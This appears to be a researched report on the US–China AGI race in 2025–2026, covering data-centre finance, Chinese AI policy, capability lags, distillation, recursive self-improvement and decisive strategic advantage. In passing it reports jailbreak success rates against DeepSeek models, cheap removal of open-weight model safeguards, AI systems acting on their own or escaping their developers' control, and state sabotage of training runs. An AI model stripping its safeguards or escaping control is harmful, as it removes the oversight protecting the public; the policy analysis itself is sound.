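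An early AGI would probably make the campuses more valuable, since everybody would want to use it. What they would earn if AGI came late matters more. Brookfield's estimate for Paducah allows a rough calculation of their annual cost. About $30 billion of the $100 billion will go on construction and power equipment, and about $70 billion on computing equipment. If the former lasts 20 years and the latter five, the campus costs $1.5 billion plus $14 billion a year, or $15.5 billion for 1.8 gigawatts. At the same rate, 10 gigawatts costs about $86 billion a year, before fuel, staff and interest.

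OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion would have paid for about 1.5 gigawatts if the company had spent money on nothing else. In late September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, enough for about 8 gigawatts. So ordinary sales of chatbots and coding tools might support a campus like the one in Ohio if they keep growing, even if AGI doesn't arrive by any particular date. When Altman was at the White House in January 2025, OpenAI's revenue was a few billion dollars a year. Investors then had to believe in either AGI or an extraordinary rise in sales, and so far sales have risen that way. OpenAI's goal is $280 billion a year by about 2030, more than twenty times its 2025 revenue, so its products still need to improve a great deal.

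A delay would reduce the value of the chips most, because a processor installed in 2026 will be nearly worthless by the mid-2030s, while the land, power plants and cooling pipes will still be useful. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a similar point when he said OpenAI could upgrade the Ohio site with each new generation of chips. But on Brookfield's figures, the parts that last make up less than a third of the cost, and each upgrade means buying the rest again.

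The lenders have not relied on anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive. If OpenAI abandoned the lease, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell the site, according to *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times. If the site sold at a loss, Nvidia would cover the difference, up to $105 billion for the completed first phase. Nvidia had first considered guaranteeing the full 10 gigawatts, which could have come to $250 billion, and its shares fell 5% when the Journal reported those talks. The guarantee makes it possible to finance a data centre whose tenant may not be able to pay.

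Son and Altman both gained from the belief that AGI was close. SoftBank was about to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and its subsidiary now wants to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $50 billion. At the Tokyo event in February 2025 where Son brought his date forward, he and Altman also launched a venture to sell OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies. Oracle and Nvidia sell what the data centres need. The forecasts may still be sincere. Son has staked a large part of SoftBank's money on his, and he'll lose heavily if OpenAI fails. But an investor can profit from a rising share price well before anyone knows whether the forecast was right, so his investment is weaker evidence about the date than it looks.

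## What is known of China's AGI ambitions and progress, 2025–2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement. Americans who wanted a bigger national AI effort soon cited it as proof that China was close behind in a race to AGI. That claim implies that the Chinese government wants AGI, that Chinese companies want it, and that they are near enough to get it first. Several companies have said publicly that they want to build AGI. The government's main aim seems to be to spread AI through the economy, with research on more general systems a smaller part of its policy. Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months on most measures, and China is much further behind in computing power.

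### How Americans used R1

R1 was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, which had come out in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that its competitor DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which also competes with DeepSeek, was less impressed, writing that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. He argued that Washington should tighten its controls on chip exports, because he expected AI smarter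 than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a model near the frontier. It was weaker evidence of what the Chinese state was doing, because High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, paid for the work. The government took notice quickly, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and one with Xi Jinping four weeks later. Neither R1 nor these meetings are enough to show that China has a state AGI project, so anyone who cites such a project as a reason for a US one needs other evidence.

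### The Chinese term for AGI

Much of that evidence depends on the translation of one phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It literally means "general artificial intelligence", and translators often render it as AGI. But "general" describes the AI in the Chinese phrase, much as in "general-purpose computer", whereas in "artificial general intelligence" it describes the intelligence, which invites comparison with the human mind. Chinese translators use the same phrase for the "general-purpose AI" that European law regulates, a category that includes the models behind today's chatbots.

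In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, Luong (2026) translates the Chinese term as "general AI" and contrasts it with the commission's own definition of AGI. Luong explains that in Chinese documents the term means broadly capable AI, whether or not it matches human ability, and is associated with practical aims such as raising factory productivity. Luong takes the translation from a 2022 paper by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hannas and his colleagues nonetheless believe that China is deliberately pursuing general AI.

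A Chinese city that sets up what an English translation calls an "AGI fund" may be paying for customer-service chatbots or for an attempt to build a human-level mind, since Chinese scientists also use the original Chinese phrase for the latter. The rest of the document usually helps clarify which is meant, for example if it compares the system with people or describes it as something nobody has built yet. Companies often make this meaning clear by writing "AGI" in English letters.

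### What the government's plans ask for

China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject, according to Lin (2026) in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Garrison Lovely had already argued that the plan's targets describe a large industry, not machines that could do all human work. The plan aimed to put AI in factories, hospitals, transport, public administration and the armed forces. China's top leaders took up general AI as a theme only after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks.

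In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI+" initiative. Its main targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with existing models. Luong describes widespread adoption as the organising principle of the whole policy.

The draft of the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, is more ambitious. It calls for China to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence" and mentions AI agents, models that handle several kinds of data, and "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The planners probably had something more capable than today's chatbots in mind, since there would be little need to explore pathways to technology that already exists. But the passage that Luong quotes has no deadline and no comparison with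 human abilities, and it moves straight on to improving models through practical use.

The planners wrote about chips with much more urgency. They called for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls, according to Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee that April. Chan compares the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. China had been working on this for decades, but the effort sped up after the first Trump administration cut the electronics company Huawei off from TSMC's factories and the Biden administration restricted AI chips. The effort is aimed at chips rather than AGI, though the chips would be useful to whoever in China later tried to build AGI.

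### Institutes, cities and companies

Some public bodies in China do aim at human-like intelligence. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2024 it showed a virtual child called Tong Tong, which sets itself tasks such as wiping up spilled milk. The institute compared it to a three- or four-year-old. Zhu, who is also a member of a national political advisory body, proposed there in 2023 that China give general AI the status it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Nothing public suggests that the leadership agreed, so his proposal seems to have had little success, like the commission's in Washington.

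Local programmes often use both meanings at once. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote general AI, which offered help with computing power and training data and encouraged uses in medicine and government services. They also supported research on embodied AI and brain-inspired systems as new routes to general AI. Several poorer provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by as much as half, but Luong notes that data centres in those regions were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. A government rushing to build AGI would presumably try to use the idle equipment, although some of it may be unsuitable for training large models.

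The companies' ambitions are clearer. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek was aiming for AGI, which might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He said the company's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal, and by September he described it as a step towards superintelligence. Wu has the same interest in such forecasts as American executives do, because Alibaba sells cloud computing. DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress in 2024, so Liang's statement is somewhat better evidence of what he believed.

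Other Chinese executives have set different priorities. The head of Baidu, the search company, said that China probably could not match what Google and OpenAI spend on training models but was closer to the applications. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but he thinks most Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and robots.

A Chinese company could build AGI even if its government had never asked for it. OpenAI set out to build AGI as a private organisation, and the US government became interested later. The premise that China is a rival in developing AGI could therefore hold even if the Chinese state has other priorities. It would then be a claim about a few companies and their budgets, which outsiders can check more easily than the Politburo's thinking.

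### Two interpretations of Chinese policy

Hannas and his colleagues at CSET have argued in several papers that China is pursuing general AI by more than one route. Many Chinese scientists doubt that large language models will be enough, and state-backed institutes also work on brain-inspired systems and embodied AI. *China's Embodied AI: A Path to AGI*, which the group published in December 2025, counted 43 papers on embodied AI from Tsinghua University between 2022 and September 2025, the most of any Chinese institution, and 18 companies that had come out of the university by 2025. If CSET's researchers are right, Americans who judge China by its language models and chips could miss important work on general AI.

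Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies how China makes AI policy, and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University both think the Chinese government mainly wants industry to adopt AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, changed the balance of power slowly, and that the winners were the countries that spread them most widely, regardless of who invented them. A government that thinks this way would care more about trained engineers and factory software than about building the first AGI. According to Chan, "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI".

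These views conflict less than they seem to, because a government can pay for research on general AI while putting most of its effort into adoption. They differ on whether Chinese leaders think there is a race with a finish line, and the evidence on this favours Sheehan, Ding and Chan. The AI+ targets measure how much AI is used, and the government has not publicly gathered the country's best researchers and chips into one programme. It also encourages companies to release models that anyone, including Americans, can download, which it would have good reason to stop if it expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power.

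CSET's best evidence is the passage about pathways in the five-year plan and the public funding for researchers like Zhu. That shows a real interest in general AI, but long-term research falls short of a crash programme. Papers and spin-off companies show only that a field is active, and that activity can include narrower work such as warehouse robots.

All this evidence is public, and China's government may have plans it has not disclosed. Policy can also change before a five-year plan ends. In a November 2026 report described below, two House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, one of the better arguments for the adoption view would no longer hold.

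A Chinese policy of adopting AI rather than racing to build AGI removes much of the reason for an emergency US national project. A highly public American programme might also prompt China to start racing.

### "Two Loops"

Luong suggests that China could gain the advantage without winning the contest American companies are fighting. In the first of the two loops, which involves software, Chinese companies release open-weight models, developers everywhere adapt them, and the companies learn from the results. By the end of 2025, the online library Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

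The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer trains a small model on pictures from its production line, the model inspects new products, and the inspections produce more data to improve it. Small models do not need the best chips, so American export controls hardly affect this loop. According to Luong, many Chinese researchers see AI that works in the physical world as a likely route to AGI. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, for instance, thinks language models must interact with the world to understand how it behaves.

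If they are right, an American project built around one huge computing cluster would depend entirely on a single route to AGI. Luong warns that American companies and policy are suited to only one path, and asks Congress to consider extending the Genesis Mission's approach to manufacturing and logistics. Luong repeats the commission's definition of AGI but does not renew its call, made sixteen months earlier, for a programme to build it.

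The download figures support the first loop well, but the evidence for the second is thin. A factory in Guangdong cited by Luong saved about $140,000 a year by using AI to inspect its products, but there is no sign that its data improved a general model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in late 2025, against 28.3% in the United States, though its Chinese data were less complete. By Chan's account, the robot maker Unitree said it had built just over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a small fleet from which to learn about the world.

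A table in the paper also wrongly lists R1 as built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which could lead a reader to conclude that R1 was partly an American model. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3, and used Qwen and Llama for a set of smaller models that it trained on R1's answers.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from 39 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI measures China's lag as the time Chinese developers took to reach a score that an American model had already reached. In early 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

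In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model from any country lagged the best model of any kind by only about three months. This shorter figure doesn't measure China's lag alone, because Meta, an American company, made some of the leading open-weight models in those years.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. A country could be close behind in finding software flaws and much further behind in other work, such as running a long research project. Chan, looking across many kinds of test, puts the lag at "several months or more".

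In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini did about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. These results show the gap on one date, and converting it into months would require knowing how fast the scores were rising.

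The gap between Chinese and American models has nearly closed for a time on some measures. Luong reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, at a quarter of the price. American companies have released several stronger models since.

The published estimates of China's lag may also be too low. They compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies sometimes do not release their best models. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar problems. All of these estimates put American companies ahead without a national project, and no plausible correction would put China in the lead.

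### The gap in computing power

Chinese developers use so much less computing power than American ones that they would be expected to trail by much more than seven months. In Luong's comparison of the largest known training runs of 2025, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max. xAI's total was about 33 times as large, a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude. At Aschenbrenner's trend rate for training compute, that put Alibaba three years behind.

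Spending shows a similar gap. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, and China's main cloud companies less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was much higher, at $98 billion. By these estimates, the American companies spent roughly four to nine times as much. Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026, while the four American companies planned to roughly double theirs.

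Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders with much less computing power, partly through better methods. They rely heavily on designs that activate only a fraction of the model for each word, and they save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Chan also lists smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. How much of China's progress depends on distillation has become a political question in Washington.

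### The House report on extraction

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) covers the models' origins, data and training, including possible unauthorised distillation. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen drew on hearings, agency advisories and classified briefings. They also heard from three companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

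In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen conclude that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. American companies have made similar accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had carried out more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

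These findings are good evidence of large-scale distillation, but they do not show how much of China's progress it explains. Measuring that would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without answers from American models, which outsiders cannot do. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but thinks they cannot fully explain Chinese progress. He argues that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish. One example is DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation, which other Chinese developers have adopted.

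If the chairmen are right, their finding weakens the claim that China could reach AGI first, because a developer that depends on copying a better model will usually remain behind whoever builds it. Some of the benefit of an American project would also pass to China as soon as the public could use the result. A project to reach AGI sooner would then do less for the American lead than better protection against extraction, which companies can work on without a crash programme.

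The chairmen also dispute the usual estimate of the lag, writing that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their example is the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In September 2026, an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Five months is close to six and within the British institute's range. It is more worrying that anyone can download the model and, for a few thousand dollars, remove its safeguards, because that makes the lag less useful for defence.

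The chairmen made 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an American alternative that is as cheap and as good. Wanting such an alternative might justify public support for open-weight models, but giving companies a cheaper chatbot does not require AGI.

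### Chips in late 2026

The commission's annual report, published two days before the House report, suggests that China's shortage of computing power will last for some time. According to UA.News, the commissioners found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips remain behind those of the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and that China still has problems making processors, memory and chipmaking equipment. China also lacks a substitute for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use.

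Units linked to China's armed forces repeatedly sought Nvidia's best chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to procurement records from 2019 to 2025 reported by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. They would have less reason to break American rules if they were satisfied with Huawei's chips. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely, in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this in the week of the commission's report.

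China is making more of its own chips. They accounted for nearly 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, Chan reports, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. For 2026, Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest chips and Cambricon 500,000. Even if both meet their targets, they will make 1.25 million chips, each much weaker than Nvidia's latest. OpenAI's New Mexico campus alone is due to hold the equivalent of about four times as many H100s by the end of 2028. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they use older ones in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

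Chinese officials say publicly that they have no interest in American chips. But analysts in Beijing and Shanghai privately admit that the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without them, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. The analysts also fear that Chinese chips may arrive too late, even if the country solves its manufacturing problems within a few years.

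That fear is strongest for anyone who expects AI to take over AI research. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described recursive self-improvement as central to the American debate about technology controls. Human researchers with good ideas can partly make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's did. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips, and a seven-month lag could start to grow. Export controls would then protect the American lead better than they do now, and would cost the public much less than a Manhattan Project. If AI research remains mostly human work, Chinese companies can probably stay a few months behind, with or without an American project.

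## The dispute over whether being first would be decisive, 2025–2026

American companies lead Chinese ones by several months on most measures. The value of this lead depends on what happens after someone builds AGI. If progress continues at its usual pace, the runner-up will build it a few months later and little will have changed. If AGI makes AI research several times faster, a lead of a few months could leave the two countries with very different weapons. In September 2026 a group of researchers, most of them economists, estimated that AI did not yet speed up its own development enough for the process to sustain itself, though the effect seemed to be growing. Even a large lead might not bring dominance, because the country that is behind may still have nuclear weapons and can sabotage the leader's project or steal from it.

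### From Bostrom's book to the project proposals

Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. The answer depended largely on how long it took to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it together, but if it took days, one might finish before the next had started. Bostrom thought people should take a fast or moderate transition seriously, though he did not rule out a slow one.

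The bar for such an advantage is high. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating other countries may also be much harder than threatening to destroy them, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every attack. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not meet this standard. The United States could destroy cities, though it had only a handful of bombs at first, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

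Advocates of an American lead made a goal of the possibility Bostrom had described. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman quote both men as examples of the argument for racing. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project did not explain what the winner would gain.

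### The steps of the argument

The argument that being first would be decisive has four steps:

1. A country, or a company in it, builds AGI before anyone else.
2. It sets thousands of copies of the AGI to work on AI research.
3. Research speeds up, and the lead over the runner-up widens.
4. The leader uses its better AI to develop weapons that overcome the rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, before the rival can catch up or interfere.

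*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI carries out with no human involvement. In its example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even this workforce might speed up progress only tenfold, as Aschenbrenner had assumed.

Only the first step requires a country to win a race to AGI. The others depend on what AGI can do and how rivals respond, so they could fail even if the country wins.

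### How a four-month lead could grow

If a measure of AI capability doubles every D months, and the runner-up reaches each level L months after the leader, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). If progress accelerates, D shrinks and the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability.

One possible measure of the lead is the length of task a model can complete, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if the runner-up is four months behind, the leader's AI can do tasks twice as long, such as a two-week task when the runner-up's can do a one-week task. If AGI cuts the doubling time to one month and the lag stays at four months, the leader's AI can do tasks 2^4, or 16, times as long.

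| Lag | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4,096 |

The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how to convert a 16-fold lead in the length of tasks into a lead in military strength.

The formula does not include the year in which AGI arrives, so AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2037 give the same factor if the lag and the doubling time are the same. At the old pace of doubling, the lag would have to grow from 4 months to 16 to give the same factor as monthly doubling with a 4-month lag. A national project that brought AGI forward would increase the factor only if it also lengthened the lag, and Chinese developers who copied its results would shorten the lag again.

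The gap would also take time to widen. On the day the leader gets AGI, it is still ahead by a factor of two. Over the next four months, its AI doubles four times, while the runner-up, still at the old pace, doubles once and reaches AGI itself. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 16, and the factor stays there while both double every month.

But the fast period might not last. Suppose it ends after four months for each of them, and progress then returns to the old pace. The runner-up goes through its own fast period while the leader has slowed down, and four months later the factor is back to 2. The leader would have been more than eight times ahead for less than three months, so it would have to use its advantage quickly.

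### Anthropic's index of Claude-led research

Anthropic published the best public figures on automated AI research in September 2026, in an index of how much of its own research its Claude models carry out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated with people or took a larger role in more than 90% of the work.

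Claude did none of the work at AL5, where it would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. AL5 is close to what Hendrycks and his co-authors mean by an intelligence recursion, so by Anthropic's account the recursion had not begun.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report published on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the industry's lack of a standard method. A high figure is good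 advertising for Claude. It also supported Amodei's call for slower AI development, made five days before the index came out.

More importantly, the index measures who does the work and is a poor guide to how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the old time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. For it to go four times as fast, 75% of the work would have to take no time. This calculation understates Claude's effect because Claude also speeds up tasks it shares with people, but the slowest remaining step still matters most. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human reviewers have become the bottleneck.

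### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without growth in research staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It could begin while people still do some of the research, or fail to begin even after AI does all of it if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

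They describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. If it leads to less, the effect fades unless developers keep adding people and chips.

The estimate has three parts:

- *Research to algorithms.* The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, such as staff and chips for experiments. So 1% more research effort has brought about 1% more efficiency.
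- *Algorithms to capability.* A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- *Capability to research.* Nobody has measured how much more research gets done when a model's score rises by one point.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point. Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the gains Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before studies had shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude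 that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration.

But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is over the threshold. If the true gain over those 8 points was only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the figure would be 9%. The conclusion depends on when the gains came and on whether engineers can judge their own productivity.

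Cunningham and colleagues do think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

There are also several reasons why an acceleration might stall:

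- *Experiments.* Computers for testing ideas could run short, as Aschenbrenner had acknowledged. In 2024, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments.
- *Scale.* Some new algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. A developer with a thousand brilliant new algorithms and no new chips would then soon get stuck.
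- *Ceilings.* If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Progress would come in a spurt and then slow down, as in the example where the leader's advantage lasts less than three months.

The problem of scale would slow everyone down but would probably hurt China more, since its developers have far fewer chips. It could therefore preserve an American lead while preventing the explosive growth that would make the lead decisive.

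In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. If capability also grew three times as fast, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of 8 in capability. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the METR figures, because an AI might be able to build a successor without doing it three times as fast as people and AI now do together.

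### From a lead in AI to military superiority

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has treated a decisive weapon as a possibility to prepare for. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. The first of his five problems was that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon" and give whoever had it a large first-mover advantage. His example was software extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The other four were gradual shifts in power between countries, amateurs who could make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states.

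Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure might give a country this advantage. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear threat as well. That might require sensors that reveal every submarine in the ocean, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that works.

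*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists questions for anyone who claims that AI could bring world domination, including what materials the plan needs, what could counter it, and how long the leader would have to keep control of the AI. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, but ocean sensors and missile interceptors need factories, test ranges and probably years of construction, even if an AI could design them in a week. Satellites could watch much of that construction.

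Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect cyberweapons first. They think AI is more likely to accelerate in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier ones. A sudden lead might therefore bring subnuclear dominance well before it brought a strategic monopoly. The leader could do a rival great harm but would still risk nuclear retaliation. A strategic monopoly remains possible, since a cyberattack might also disrupt the systems that command nuclear forces, but advocates of a race have not shown how a country would ensure that it gained one.

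Events in 2026 offer a small test of whether being first is decisive. The United States gained no obvious dominance in the five months before a Chinese open-weight model could build cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was far less capable than Mitre's million programmers, and nobody was trying to use it for conquest.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants respond to a national security crisis caused by AGI. Such exercises are useful whichever country gets AGI first, and even if being first does not matter much.

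### Sabotage as a reply to a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They agree with advocates of a race that sole possession of superintelligence might give an overwhelming advantage, like the Conquistadors' over the Aztecs, but object that no rival would wait for that to happen.

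Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would have to fear an American superintelligence project whether it succeeded or failed. The United States could use a system it controlled to dominate China, and a system it lost control of could threaten everybody. China would therefore try to disable the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They argue that neither side has much reason to try for dominance if both expect sabotage.

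A state could start by having spies read a laboratory's internal messages and hackers quietly spoil a training run, which would be hard to notice because training often goes wrong anyway. It could then move on to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to missiles. Putting data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and spies and hackers could still get in.

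Hendrycks and colleagues apply this to the congressional commission's Manhattan Project. They imagine the government sending chips to a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, where top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, would work on superintelligence. The commission itself proposed contracts with companies and mentioned neither a compound nor a global monopoly, but Chinese leaders might well see its call for "racing" as a bid for dominance. Putting the work in one place would also make it easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman raise the same problem with the strict security that advocates want.

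One reply is that sabotage may not work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. These cases show that governments think seriously about stopping a rival's weapon, but they are weaker evidence that governments will act, or that an attack does more than delay the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, add that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable.

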